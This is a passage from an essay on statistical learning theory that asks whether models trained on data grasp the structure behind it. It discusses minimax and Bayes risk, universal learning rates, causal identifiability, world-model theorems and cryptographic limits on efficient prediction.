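Adding structures to the class helps detect this kind of luck. The hard-coded learner fails once the class also includes the strict rule. The minimax definition therefore partly meets Pritchard's demand that understanding come from a reliable method, since a learner with low worst-case risk would also have done well on any other source in the class. But the definition only concerns what learners return, so we can't use it to determine how a method works or whether the resulting model contains anything like a map of its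 source.

At the other extreme, if the class contains every possible rule, no learner can succeed. This result is known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely inputs, every way of labelling them is possible, and the opponent chooses each label by tossing a fair coin. After 512 samples, on average about 61 percent of the inputs have not appeared. The labels the learner has seen contain no information about the rest, so whatever it does, it gets half of the rest wrong on average. Its error rate averaged over all labellings is therefore at least about 30 percent, so there must be at least one labelling for which its error rate is at least that high.

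Sutherland's proof uses a simpler count. Since 512 samples can cover at most half of the inputs, the expected error rate for some labelling is at least one quarter. For that labelling, the learner's error rate therefore exceeds one eighth with probability at least one seventh. If there are far more inputs than samples, almost every test input is new, and the guarantee is no better than guessing. *Crash course on learning theory, part 1* says this is too obvious to be called a "theorem".

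The argument works even if a class doesn't contain every rule, as long as for any number m there are 2m inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. No sample size is then large enough for all the rules in the class. But the hard rule can depend on the learner and the number of samples, so there may be no single rule that a given learner fails to learn no matter how many samples it gets.

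People sometimes overlook this dependence. In a paper Sutherland discusses, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that engineers can't build human-like AI by learning from data, because the problem is computationally intractable. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, their theorem implies that every fast learner fails on some distributions. But a minimax lower bound for a class implies little about any particular member, so it doesn't follow that human behaviour is one of those distributions. As Sutherland points out, a distribution in which the response is always "banana please" is very easy to learn.

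Useful guarantees need a class somewhere between these extremes. Valiant gives the example of an urn full of marbles. If every marble is a different type, a small sample reveals almost nothing about the rest. But if we know there are only ten types, a little over 2,900 draws have a more than 99 percent chance of including types that together make up at least 99 percent of the marbles. This holds however common or rare each type is.

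A restriction that makes learning possible may not make it practical. According to *Crash course on learning theory, part 1*, the nearest-neighbour rule learns if the probability of each label changes only gradually as the input changes. But the number of samples it needs grows roughly as 1/ε^(d+1), where ε is the acceptable shortfall in error rate and d is the number of coordinates in each input. With ten coordinates and a shortfall of 0.1, it needs on the order of a hundred billion samples.

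We can't use the data to choose a class until we have made some assumption about how they arose. Sutherland links this to David Hume's problem of induction. The sun has risen every day so far, but that doesn't logically imply that it will rise tomorrow. The class is fairly obvious in a coin-tossing problem, but nobody can write down the set of structures that might have produced text, so nobody can calculate a minimax risk for learning from the internet.

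Minimax success guarantees nothing about environments outside the chosen class. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between a good action and a bad one. The class contains only environments in which each observation depends on the current action and on chance, like the payout of a slot machine. Consider a policy that takes the bad action as long as its observations alternate perfectly between two values, and the good action ever after. In every environment in the class, the alternation is bound to break down, usually within a few steps, so the policy has very low regret. In an environment that always alternates, it takes the bad action forever. The policy is contrived, but low worst-case regret over the class does not rule it out.

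### Guarantees for learners and for trained models

The minimax learner for the coin has a risk of 0.00207 whatever the coin's probability of heads, but the error of any single estimate depends on that probability. For example, the learner returns 0.136 after ten heads in 100 tosses. If the coin always landed heads, the squared error of that estimate would be about 0.75. This doesn't count against the learner, because such a coin would have produced different data, and the learner would have returned a different estimate.

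Once training is over, a network is a fixed function, and it would be unreasonable to require this one function to be right about every structure that might have produced other data. How well its training procedure would have performed on a different source is a fact about the procedure rather than the network. Measuring that would require training new networks on data from other structures.

The exception is a trained model that is also a learner, like the foundation models that Vafa and colleagues study. It can learn from new data through examples in its prompt or through fine-tuning, which adjusts its parameters further. Minimax risk applies in both cases, but with fine-tuning it also depends on the method of adjustment.

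For instance, a researcher could put 100 tosses of a coin in a language model's prompt and record the probability it gives to heads on the next toss. The researcher could repeat this with many coins and many sets of tosses, estimate the model's risk for each coin, and compare the largest risk with 1/484. If the two were close, that would show that the model learns well from coin tosses in its prompt, but not that its original training had uncovered the structure behind its training text, unless there was some further reason to connect the two abilities.

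### Worst cases over structures, inputs and tasks

People who say that a model should be good "in the worst case" may mean any of three things. The two rules for comparing numbers show how they differ.

A worst case over *structures* is taken over the rules that could have produced the labels. It applies to a learner, which has to do well whether the true rule is "at least as large" or "strictly larger". Wald's minimax risk and PAC learning both use this worst case.

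A worst case over *inputs* evaluates a trained model on a fixed rule. György and colleagues write it as the supremum over inputs x of the expected loss on x, and they call minimizing it exact learning. They point out that it equals the worst average loss over all distributions of test inputs, because one of those distributions puts all its weight on the worst input. PAC learning also allows any distribution, but the training samples and test inputs must come from the same one. If the test consisted entirely of equal pairs, a model that had learned the wrong comparison rule would have an error rate of 100 percent instead of about 0.1 percent.

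A worst case over *tasks* keeps the structure fixed and changes what the model has to do, such as label pairs, report the difference between two numbers or sort a list of ten. Some tasks are harder than others for anyone, so regret is usually a better measure than raw loss. The set of tasks has to be stated, just as the class of structures does, because otherwise someone could pick a task that needs information the model never received. The worst case applies to the trained model itself if the model has to perform each task without first getting examples of it, whereas with examples the result measures how well the model learns from them.

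Success in one of these senses doesn't guarantee success in the others. After 512 samples, the learner that tosses a coin when in doubt has a tiny expected error rate under both rules, but about 30 percent of the time it returns a model that gets every equal pair wrong. A program with the correct rule written into it gets every pair right, but it would be wrong if the other rule were true. A model that labels every pair correctly may still be unable to output the distance between the two numbers.

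## Why judge by the worst case rather than the average?

Suppose someone has 512 samples with which to decide between the two comparison rules, "at least as large" and "strictly larger", and thinks the first is nine times as likely as the second. A learner that ignores the samples and always returns "at least as large" will be wrong 10 percent of the time on average. The minimax learner, which tosses a coin when the samples fit both rules, will be wrong about 30 percent of the time. The learner that ignores the samples therefore does better on average, but its worst-case error rate is 100 percent, because it always fails if the strict rule is true.

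### Bayes risk and the least favourable prior

The nine-to-one odds are a prior, a probability distribution over the structures in the class that someone chooses before seeing any data. A learner's Bayes risk is its risk averaged over the structures, weighted by the prior π:

Bayes risk = E_{P∼π} E[L(A(S), P)]

Bayes risk replaces the supremum in the minimax expression with an average. In the example, the learner with the lowest Bayes risk returns the rule that fits the samples, or "at least as large" if both fit. It fails only if the strict rule is true and no sample separates the two, which has probability 0.1 × 0.61, or about 6 percent.

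An average can't exceed a maximum, so the lowest achievable Bayes risk is never higher than the minimax risk, whatever the prior. The least favourable prior is the one that brings the two closest. Here it gives each rule a probability of one half. Any guess is then wrong half the time when the samples fit both rules, so every learner fails at least 30 percent of the time on average, which equals the minimax risk. The bell-shaped distribution in the coin proof served the same purpose.

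The minimax standard is therefore not as free of priors as its defenders sometimes suggest. When the two risks coincide, the minimax learner acts like someone who believes the least favourable prior. Jeon and Van Roy recall a more general result from decision theory, that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms of rationality acts as if they assigned subjective probabilities to events. But someone who uses the minimax standard, unlike someone who uses Bayes risk, doesn't have to defend those probabilities as true.

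In an online comment, the learning theorist Pathak suggests a position in between, which is to take the worst case over a set of priors. This is the ordinary worst case if the set contains every prior and the Bayesian average if it contains only one. Someone who is sure only that the strict rule has a probability of at most 20 percent could still fall back on "at least as large", knowing that the average failure rate is at most 12 percent.

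### Regret

Risk also depends on how noisy the source is, and failing to predict noise doesn't show a lack of understanding. Minimax regret, the smallest worst-case regret that any learner can achieve, is therefore a better standard for judging understanding than minimax risk.

However, regret depends on the alternatives used for comparison. Suppose it rains exactly when the barometer has fallen. If the only alternatives are "always predict rain" and "never predict rain", a forecaster can have zero regret without ever looking at the barometer.

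A learner can also achieve low worst-case regret by hedging between structures instead of identifying the right one. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) compares a learner's squared error with that of the best of M given functions. A learner that has to return one of the functions has a worst-case regret of at least about √(log M / n) after n samples, while a learner that may average several can achieve about log M / n. For a thousand functions and 10,000 samples, ignoring constants, these rates are about 0.026 and 0.0007. When two functions are almost equally good, a learner that has to choose will sometimes choose wrongly. Averaging them helps because, wherever they disagree, the squared error of their average is lower than the average of their squared errors.

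### One learning curve for each structure

*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) objects that the minimax standard allows the worst structure to change with the sample size. In practice, the source of the data usually stays the same as the sample grows.

Worst-case error can fall much more slowly than the error on a fixed source. Suppose two rules disagree on a fraction p of inputs, and a learner returns the wrong one until a sample separates them. Its expected error after n samples is p(1−p)ⁿ. If p is 1/101, the error is 0.0037 after 100 samples and 0.0000005 after 1,000. If the class allows every value of p, 1/101 is the worst value for 100 samples, but the worst for 1,000 is 1/1001, which gives an error of 0.00037. Ten times as much data therefore divides the error by nearly 8,000 when p is fixed at 1/101, but only by about ten in the worst case.

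A pointwise guarantee, which Bousquet and colleagues call universal, gives each structure its own learning curve. A class is learnable at rate R in this sense if there is one learner such that, for every P, there are positive constants C and c with

E[error rate of A(S)] ≤ C · R(cn) for every n

*On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) distinguishes its setting from PAC learning by the order of the quantifiers. In PAC learning, the same constants must work for every distribution, whereas in the paper's setting they may depend on the distribution P.

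For classes with at least three rules, Bousquet and colleagues prove that only three optimal rates are possible as the number of samples n grows: the error falls exponentially, in proportion to 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly. Their theorem assumes that rules in the class can come as close as desired to fitting the source perfectly. Without that assumption, there are four possible rates, according to *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026).

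One of the paper's examples is a class of rules that is easy to learn pointwise but impossible to learn uniformly. Divide the inputs into infinitely many groups, with one input in the first group, two in the second, and so on. Each rule assigns 1 to any subset of the inputs in one group and 0 to everything else. A learner can memorise the inputs it has seen labelled 1 and answer 0 for the rest. Any particular rule assigns 1 to only finitely many inputs, so the learner's error falls exponentially with the number of samples. Suppose a rule assigns 1 to all 1,000 inputs in the thousandth group, and each of them is equally likely to be sampled. The expected error is 61 percent after 500 samples, but less than 0.005 percent after 10,000.

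But no sample size is enough for the whole class. With the same 10,000 samples, the memorising learner would be wrong 99 percent of the time if the rule did this to group 1,000,000. Other learners have the same problem. For any number of samples n, there is a group with 2n inputs, and the rules can label those inputs in every possible way, so the no-free-lunch argument applies.

This example shows that meeting the pointwise standard is a poor reason to credit a learner with understanding. The learner achieves the fastest possible kind of rate by memorising, which on Freeborn's account involves no understanding. We also can't tell from the guarantee whether a given data set was large enough, because the constants depend on the unknown source. A trained model has seen only a fixed number of samples, so we shouldn't credit it with success it would reach only with more data.

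The pointwise standard describes practice better than the worst-case standard does. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) argues that real data are rarely worst-case, so PAC theory is too pessimistic to explain how well machine learning works. Bousquet and colleagues add that practitioners measure learning curves on one data source at a time. To observe the PAC rate, they would have to repeat the measurement on many sources and keep only the worst result at each sample size.

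Sometimes a learner can satisfy both standards. For finite lists of functions, Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that an averaging method called Q-aggregation achieves the best worst-case rate, and that its probability of having any regret falls exponentially on each fixed source. They also construct an infinite list for which no learner can do both. If a learner reduces its worst-case regret on that list to about 1/√n, then on some fixed source its probability of having any regret falls no faster than roughly e^(−√n), at least at infinitely many sample sizes.

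### Luck, contrived cases and caution

The best argument for judging by the worst case is that it excludes luck. A learner that always returns the rule "at least as large" can score well on an average weighted by a prior that favours that rule, but not in the worst case. This matters for understanding because we normally don't credit someone with working out an answer they would have given regardless of the evidence.

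People who understand a subject can still be fooled. An experienced botanist would misidentify a plant that had evolved to look exactly like another species in every specimen she had examined, but that would hardly show that she doesn't understand plants. We can partly account for such cases by comparing learners with the minimax risk instead of with perfection. If every learner would fail on a structure, that structure raises the minimax risk, so failing on it doesn't count against any of them. This doesn't help with contrived structures on which people fail but some specialised program succeeds. We have to leave those out of the class of structures.

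Whoever chooses the class of structures can influence the verdict. A company could choose a class that contains only structures its model is known to handle, and a critic could add structures that make the model fail. Averaging over a prior doesn't avoid this problem, since someone must choose both the class and the weights. Fixing the class before looking at the learner would prevent some abuse, as would reporting how the result changes when the class grows.

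Another objection is that minimax learners are too cautious. In the example with nine-to-one odds, choosing the learner with the best worst case raises the average failure rate from 6 to 30 percent. If the odds are well founded, the better worst case doesn't justify that increase. Pathak, who otherwise defends PAC learning, considers its focus on the worst distribution its main shortcoming, and notes that neural networks seem to work even where PAC learning is provably impossible.

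Guarding against the worst case sometimes has only a small downside. In *The Simulacrum*, Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) trained neural networks on simulated time series from many different processes. In one experiment, each process had a number α between 0 and 1 that controlled how strongly its underlying level responded to new observations. Each trained network was itself a learner, because it had to estimate α from 16 observations.

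One network learned to minimise its average squared error over all values of α. Another learned to reduce its error on the worst processes. To train it, Montero-Manso and Scharth simulated several series from each process, estimated the network's risk r on each one, and minimised

(1/ψ) · log Σ exp(ψr)

where the sum runs over the processes in a batch and ψ controls how much the worst ones dominate. For instance, if four processes have risks of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.08 and ψ is 50, the last one receives 82 percent of the weight during training instead of 25 percent.

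The second network had a lower maximum error than any other method in the comparison. Its average error was 0.038, compared with 0.037 for the first network and 0.093 for maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method. On 675 real yearly series from a forecasting competition, a network trained on the worst-case objective did slightly worse than maximum likelihood on the easier series, but its largest error was about 15 percent smaller. It had a similar but smaller advantage over a network trained on the average error. These results don't establish a minimax guarantee, because training covers only the processes that happen to be sampled and can miss rare, difficult ones.

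### When the true source is not in the class

Both Bayes risk and minimax risk assume that the problem is realizable, meaning that the class contains the true source. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses coin tosses to show what can happen when it doesn't. Suppose a learner assumes that the tosses are independent, with a fixed probability of heads, and that every value of that probability is equally likely beforehand. After h heads in n tosses, it assigns probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next toss.

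If the tosses alternate between heads and tails, the prediction approaches one half. The learner misses the pattern, but one half is the best approximation in its class. Suppose instead that the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, with each run twice as long as the last. After the run of 16 heads, the learner has seen 21 heads in 31 tosses and gives heads a probability of two thirds. The next 32 tosses are all tails. Each new run makes the prediction badly wrong again, however long the sequence continues. Taking the worst case over all fixed probabilities of heads would not have helped, because no member of that class produces such runs.

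The essay argues that this situation is unavoidable in the real world, which is more complex than any hypothesis a learner could use. Pathak replies that a learner may be able to identify a process without being able to simulate it. He imagines two possible rules for labelling networks of points. One gives the size of the largest group in which every point is connected to every other, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no connections between its points. Both are very hard to compute in general. But a learner that can choose its examples only has to ask for the label of one network in which every point is connected to every other. The first rule labels it with the number of points, and the second labels it 1. This is a fair objection to the claim that complexity alone prevents learning, but it works only because the learner already knows that one of the two rules is true.

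Infra-Bayesianism is a proposal for learning when the hypothesis class doesn't contain the truth. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that it replaces a single probability distribution with a convex set of distributions, meaning one that includes all mixtures of its members. A hypothesis can then describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis "every second toss is heads, and the others could be anything" is true of many sequences too complicated for the learner to model completely. The agent judges each course of action by the worst outcome a hypothesis allows, while still learning from data which hypotheses hold.

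*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates this with a bet. Bob thinks two unrelated yes-or-no questions each have an even chance of either answer. An opponent picks one of them, and Bob can choose to bet on his answer, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. If he assumes the opponent's choice has nothing to do with the answers, the bet looks slightly favourable. But the opponent can predict both the answers and Bob's guesses, and picks a question Bob will get wrong if either guess is wrong. Bob wins only when both guesses are right, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. An infra-Bayesian agent considers every way the opponent might choose the question. It declines the bet because betting loses money in the worst case, while declining loses nothing.

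*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an implemented agent of this kind that beats a Bayesian agent on worst-case performance, which its decision rule is designed to optimize. The theoretical guarantees for unmodelled environments remain limited. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent that has learned not to touch a hot stove and expects the worst from everything it can't model. After enough good events that none of its hypotheses can explain, its guarantees no longer apply, and it may touch the stove.

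### Reliability without reasons

A minimax guarantee over a reasonable class of structures comes close to the reliability that Pritchard requires for understanding. A low Bayes risk doesn't, because a learner can have one and still fail completely on structures to which the prior gives little weight.

A lookup table can have this kind of reliability. Suppose there are 1,000 possible combinations of symptoms, and any of them might require surgery. A learner memorises the cases it has seen and answers "no surgery" for the rest. After 100,000 samples, its expected error is below 0.4 percent under any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules for which combinations require surgery, however common each combination is. But the table contains nothing about why one patient needs surgery and another doesn't, and grasping why is what Grimm means by understanding.

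## Can i.i.d. samples single out one structure?

A lookup table contains no reasons, but a better learner might be able to work them out from the same samples. With more i.i.d. samples, a learner can estimate the distribution behind them more precisely, but it can't learn anything from them beyond that distribution. A structure is identifiable within a class if no other structure in the class produces the same distribution. If another one does, a learner can't tell which of the two is real, even with unlimited samples.

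The two comparison rules disagreed on one input in 1,024, so about 4,000 samples were enough to separate them. When two structures produce exactly the same distribution, by the same reasoning used for those rules, the minimax risk for naming the structure is at least one half for any number of samples. Learning also fails under the pointwise standard, because on at least one of the two structures the learning curve never falls to zero.

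What counts as a different structure depends on the question. *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers ask about the identifiability of hidden variables, causal relations and a model's parameters. The same question arises for languages, when a learner has to name a language from example sentences. Confusing a cause with its effect matters for understanding. Parameters are often not identifiable, but some of the differences hardly matter. For example, swapping two units inside a network, along with their connections, changes its parameters but not its function.

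### Which way the arrow points

Let X be how much a person exercises and Y how fit they are, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Consider two possible structures:

- Exercise causes fitness: X is standard normal, and Y = 0.8X + 0.6E.
- Fitness causes exercise: Y is standard normal, and X = 0.8Y + 0.6E.

A standard normal variable follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. E is standard normal noise, independent of the cause. If exercise (X) causes fitness (Y), the variance of Y is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and its covariance with X is 0.8. If fitness causes exercise, the same calculation with X and Y swapped gives the same numbers. Means, variances and the covariance determine a joint normal distribution, so the two structures produce data with the same distribution. Under either structure, people who exercise at level 2 have an average fitness of 1.6.

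Now suppose a trainer makes everyone exercise at level 2. Average fitness rises to 1.6 if exercise causes fitness, but stays at 0 if fitness causes exercise, because the trainer has then changed only an effect of fitness. A learner that has to predict this average from the original samples minimizes its worst-case squared error by answering 0.8, which gives a squared error of 0.64 under either structure. More samples would not reduce that error.

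Hidden common causes make the problem worse. Suppose Y = −X + W, where W has mean 0, variance 3.6 and covariance 1.8 with X, because something unobserved affects both. If all the variables are jointly normal, X and Y have the same joint distribution as before, but making everyone exercise at level 2 lowers average fitness to −2. Similar constructions can give any other average.

In *The Causal Description Gap* (2026), Emadi generalises this kind of example. In Emadi's definitions, a causal model has an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes and some noise, and an intervention replaces one of these equations with a constant. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost all causal models, observational data don't determine the effects of interventions. *A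 Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) states that without causal assumptions, the observational distribution never determines the effects of all interventions.

I.i.d. samples can leave out a lot of information about the structure. One of Emadi's constructions amounts to 21 lamps: a master lamp, ten in row A and ten in row B. Each lamp in row A copies the master. Each lamp in row B lights up if the master and all the row A lamps wired to it are on. Whatever the wiring, observers see all the lamps on or all of them off, with equal probability. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible wirings, and if all are equally likely, no learner can recover the right one from such samples with a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But someone who can hold lamps off needs only ten experiments, each holding off one lamp in row A to see which lamps in row B stay dark even when the master is on. Twenty trials per experiment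 would usually be enough, since the chance that the master is off in all twenty is less than one in a million.

### What restores identifiability

The lamps show that the right kind of data can supply information that passive observation leaves out. Such data can still be i.i.d. If a coin toss decides how much each person exercises, the samples are independent, come from one distribution, and reveal the effect of exercise. So the obstacle is passive observation rather than i.i.d. sampling. Text contains reports of experiments as well as observations, so it is a mixed case.

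Assumptions can also help. Emadi proves that if the noise terms are independent and every combination of values is possible, knowing which variables directly cause which is enough to derive the effects of interventions from the observational distribution. If variables share hidden causes, that knowledge may not be enough. A weaker assumption, faithfulness, is that the causal graph accounts for every statistical independence in the data. This can narrow down the possible graphs when there are three or more variables, but it can't show whether exercise causes fitness or fitness causes exercise, because the two are dependent either way.

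Sometimes the shape of the noise reveals the direction of the arrow. Suppose X and E are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y = 0.8X + 0.6E as before. To reverse the arrow, we would need X = 0.8Y plus noise that is independent of Y. (Any other coefficient would leave the noise correlated with Y.) But this noise has to be −0.12 when Y is 1.4, and 0.84 when Y is 0.2. The noise therefore depends on Y, so a learner that may assume linear equations and independent noise can rule out the reversed arrow. It could not do so in the exercise example, where the variables followed bell curves.

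### What samples leave open in a sequence model

Besides interventions, the training distribution also doesn't settle which continuation is right for a prompt that can't occur in it. Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They then gave it impossible prompts such as "abaa". The network still made the numbers of a's and b's match 43.7 percent of the time. They also trained two networks with an extra objective that rewarded or penalised this behaviour. All three networks reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they matched the numbers.

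The loss did not affect how the ordinary network handled these prompts, so Reizinger and colleagues attribute its partial success to inductive bias. Inductive bias might also explain why some networks find the right hidden variables even though other variables fit equally well.

### Hidden variables and simple functions

*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies this possibility mathematically. In its setting, hidden variables z are drawn from some distribution, and an invertible function ψ turns them into an observation x = ψ(z). A network's internal representation Φ learns the world model, up to a set of allowed transformations, if a single transformation T in the set satisfies Φ(x) = T(z) for every possible z. The set has to contain only simple transformations, such as renaming the variables, or the definition would be very easy to satisfy.

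For example, suppose cartoon faces vary in two ways. H is +1 if the face has a hat and −1 if it doesn't, and G does the same for glasses. Both values are equally likely, and H and G are independent. A network could encode H and G, or it could encode H and the product M = HG, which is +1 when the face has both items or neither. M is also +1 half the time and independent of H, and G can be recovered as HM. The two encodings contain the same information, so the pictures provide no reason to prefer one. Zhang and colleagues use a known result that continuous variables have the same problem, since one can always transform them into independent standard normal variables, rotate these, and transform back.

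To resolve this, they assume that the learner prefers simple functions. Any function of variables that are +1 or −1 can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products of those variables, with each product multiplied by a coefficient. The function's degree is the number of variables in its longest product. They measure a solution's complexity by adding the degree of the representation to the degrees of all the functions that compute answers from it.

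With only one task, computing the answer directly from the input never costs more than going through a representation. With many tasks, the learner pays for the representation once and can save on every task that the representation makes simpler. This supports one part of the compression argument, because a model that has to answer many questions about the same faces has a reason to find shared variables. But it doesn't settle which variables they will be:

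| Task | Degree using H and G | Degree using H and M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is there a hat? | 1 | 1 |
| Are there glasses? | 1 | 2 |
| Are there both or neither? | 2 | 1 |
| Are there both? | 2 | 2 |

The totals are equal, and Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If tasks are drawn uniformly from all functions of the hidden variables, their average complexity is the same under every representation that preserves the information, in the limit of many tasks. If tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables come up more often, the representation with the lowest average complexity recovers the hidden variables exactly, except possibly for their order and signs.

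The theorem makes demanding assumptions about the data: all variables are binary, every combination of hidden values can occur, and each observation fully determines the hidden values. It also assumes that the learner solves every task perfectly and finds the solution with the lowest total degree, and that the number of tasks grows without limit. Some tasks must have degree 1, so that a hidden variable can itself be the answer, though Zhang and colleagues conjecture that many settings don't need this. The network's architecture must also make low-degree functions simple to represent. Zhang and colleagues prove that with an unsuitable architecture, the simplest representation can scramble the variables.

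The result depends mostly on the assumption about tasks. If questions about whether a face has both items or neither were more common than questions about glasses, the same learner would encode H and M. The theorem therefore shows that a learner with the right bias finds the variables in which its tasks are simple. These are the source's variables only if the tasks are simple in those variables. That may often be true of the questions people ask, since people tend to have words for things that matter to many questions, but it depends on the tasks as well as the observations.

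### When no efficient model can use the structure

So far the learner has had unlimited computing time. Real models don't, and some sources look random to anything that runs fast enough. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator is a function G that stretches a short random seed of ℓ bits into a longer string of n bits. For every efficient test A, the difference

|Pr(A accepts G(seed)) − Pr(A accepts a uniformly random string)|

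must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every constant c. "Efficient" here means that the amount of computation grows no faster than some power of n, and the test may contain any fixed table of reasonable size, such as the weights of a trained network.

A generator's output can be highly structured. With a 128-bit seed and a million-bit output, at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings occur. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing time would have an average loss of at most 128 bits per string. The uniform model, which gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every bit, has a loss of a million bits per string.

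Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, proves that efficient models can't exploit this structure. Let μ be a model that can efficiently compute the probability it gives to any string, as a next-token predictor can. If μ fits the generator's output at least as well as the uniform model does, then μ must itself be almost uniform. The proof compares the two models' losses:

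f(x) = log₂(1/μ(x)) − n

This is the number of extra bits that μ needs to store the string x, compared with the uniform model.

1. Since μ fits the generator's output at least as well as the uniform model does, the average of f over that output is at most zero.
2. The average of f over truly random strings must be almost the same. Otherwise someone could build an efficient test that accepts strings with a probability that increases with μ's loss, and this test would tell the generator's output from random strings.
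3. The average of f over random strings is therefore at most negligibly above zero. But this average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the uniform distribution from μ, which is never negative and is zero only when μ is uniform.

The second step requires a limit on how large the loss can get. Fortnow argues that networks meet this requirement because their usual output function never gives any token a probability of zero. He also proves a slightly weaker result that doesn't require the limit.

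By the same reasoning, no efficient model can save even one bit on average once the strings are long enough. So a model can have the lowest loss any efficient model could achieve and still contain none of the structure. Conversely, a program with G written into it could produce perfect samples by picking random seeds, yet have no useful advantage in predicting the next bit of a sample someone else generated. For sources like this, prediction is a poor test of whether a model contains the structure.

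Sometimes a good efficient model exists but an efficient learner can't find it. Fortnow gives an example based on ciphers such as AES, a widely used encryption standard. Each sample contains an encrypted message followed by the original, and all the samples use the same secret key. A model with the key in its weights could predict every original, but learning to do so from samples would mean breaking the cipher. If the key and messages are each 128 bits long, and wrong keys give random-looking results, two samples would almost certainly rule out every wrong key. That would be enough to identify the structure, but nobody knows a feasible way to compute it from the samples.

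### Whether the hardness assumptions still hold

Fortnow's theorem and the cipher example rely on unproven assumptions about computation, but the results about causes and hidden variables don't. The theorem assumes that cryptographic pseudorandom generators exist. They do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The cipher example also needs a one-way function. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, posted on the blog Computational Complexity on 3 December 2026, Fortnow describes P versus NP as still open. He strongly believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

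Several discoveries in late 2026 came close to this assumption without refuting it. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Fortnow's theorem needs only that breaking the generator takes more than polynomial time, and the new 3-SAT algorithm is still much slower than polynomial. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the algorithm also gives nothing new for other hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem.

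On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the new US standards designed to resist quantum computers. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model separately found new methods for attacking those standards with a quantum computer, but that these methods pose no immediate threat. Such discoveries can rule out particular candidates for one-way functions, but Fortnow's theorem requires only one to survive. The assumption that one-way functions exist therefore still stands, though it remains unproved.

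Sources this hard to learn may be uncommon outside cryptography. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that we are running out of real-world problems that would still need P = NP. But a minimax standard judges a model by its worst result on any source in the class, however uncommon that source is. If the class includes pseudorandom generators, no efficient model can predict well in the worst case, so a useful standard has to exclude them or measure regret against efficient models only.

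### Is the i.i.d. assumption circular?

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, reject the i.i.d. assumption as a starting point. In their account, a machine learns a true probability only if its estimates converge to that probability and it can derive this convergence from its record of observations, without any general assumption about the data that the record doesn't imply. No finite record implies that the data are i.i.d., so PAC guarantees, which assume i.i.d. data, don't meet this requirement.

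They also consider such guarantees circular when the target is a true probability. If a coin lands heads in 50 of 100 tosses, every toss may have had an even chance of heads, or 50 tosses may have been bound to land heads and the other 50 tails. Someone who assumes that the tosses are i.i.d. rules out the second possibility in advance, and so assumes part of what the machine is supposed to learn about the probabilities.

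The assumption restricts the answer but doesn't determine it. If every toss has the same probability of heads, that probability could still be 0.5 or 0.8, and only the tosses can show which is more plausible. Kim and Kang accept that the derivation is valid, but object that its guarantee holds whatever the record contains, so the record doesn't justify the guarantee. But the guarantee is about the learner, whose estimate depends on the record. A learner that ignored its data could not have such a guarantee over a class with more than one serious possibility.

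Sometimes we also know that samples are i.i.d. because someone generated them that way, as with the walker's sequences. Kim and Kang acknowledge this for synthetic data. Their objection is stronger for internet text, which isn't a set of independent draws from one fixed distribution, so guarantees for models trained on it depend on an assumption that is at best roughly true. The negative results about causes and hidden variables hold even if the samples are i.i.d., so the objection doesn't weaken them.

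Doing without any such assumption limits what can be learned. Kim and Kang's example of successful learning is the probability of a sentence in a finite corpus of everything people have said or written up to some date. A machine with this corpus could find the probability by counting. Kim and Kang concede that the example doesn't cover sentences nobody has used yet, because the corpus doesn't determine the probabilities of those sentences.

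## Can a model produce valid output without identifying its source?

Language models constantly write sentences that nobody has written before, and nearly all of them are good English. This doesn't by itself show that the models have learned the rules of English. Computer scientists have studied the question in a simplified setting, where the source is a set of allowed strings and the samples are members of that set. In this setting, a program can learn to produce new members reliably even when no program could learn which set the samples come from.

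### Naming a language from examples

A string is a finite sequence of symbols, and a language is any set of strings. English, for example, is the set of grammatical English sentences. A collection is a list of candidate languages L₁, L₂, L₃, …, which may be infinite. The learner has the list and can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate, but it isn't told which candidate is the true language, K.

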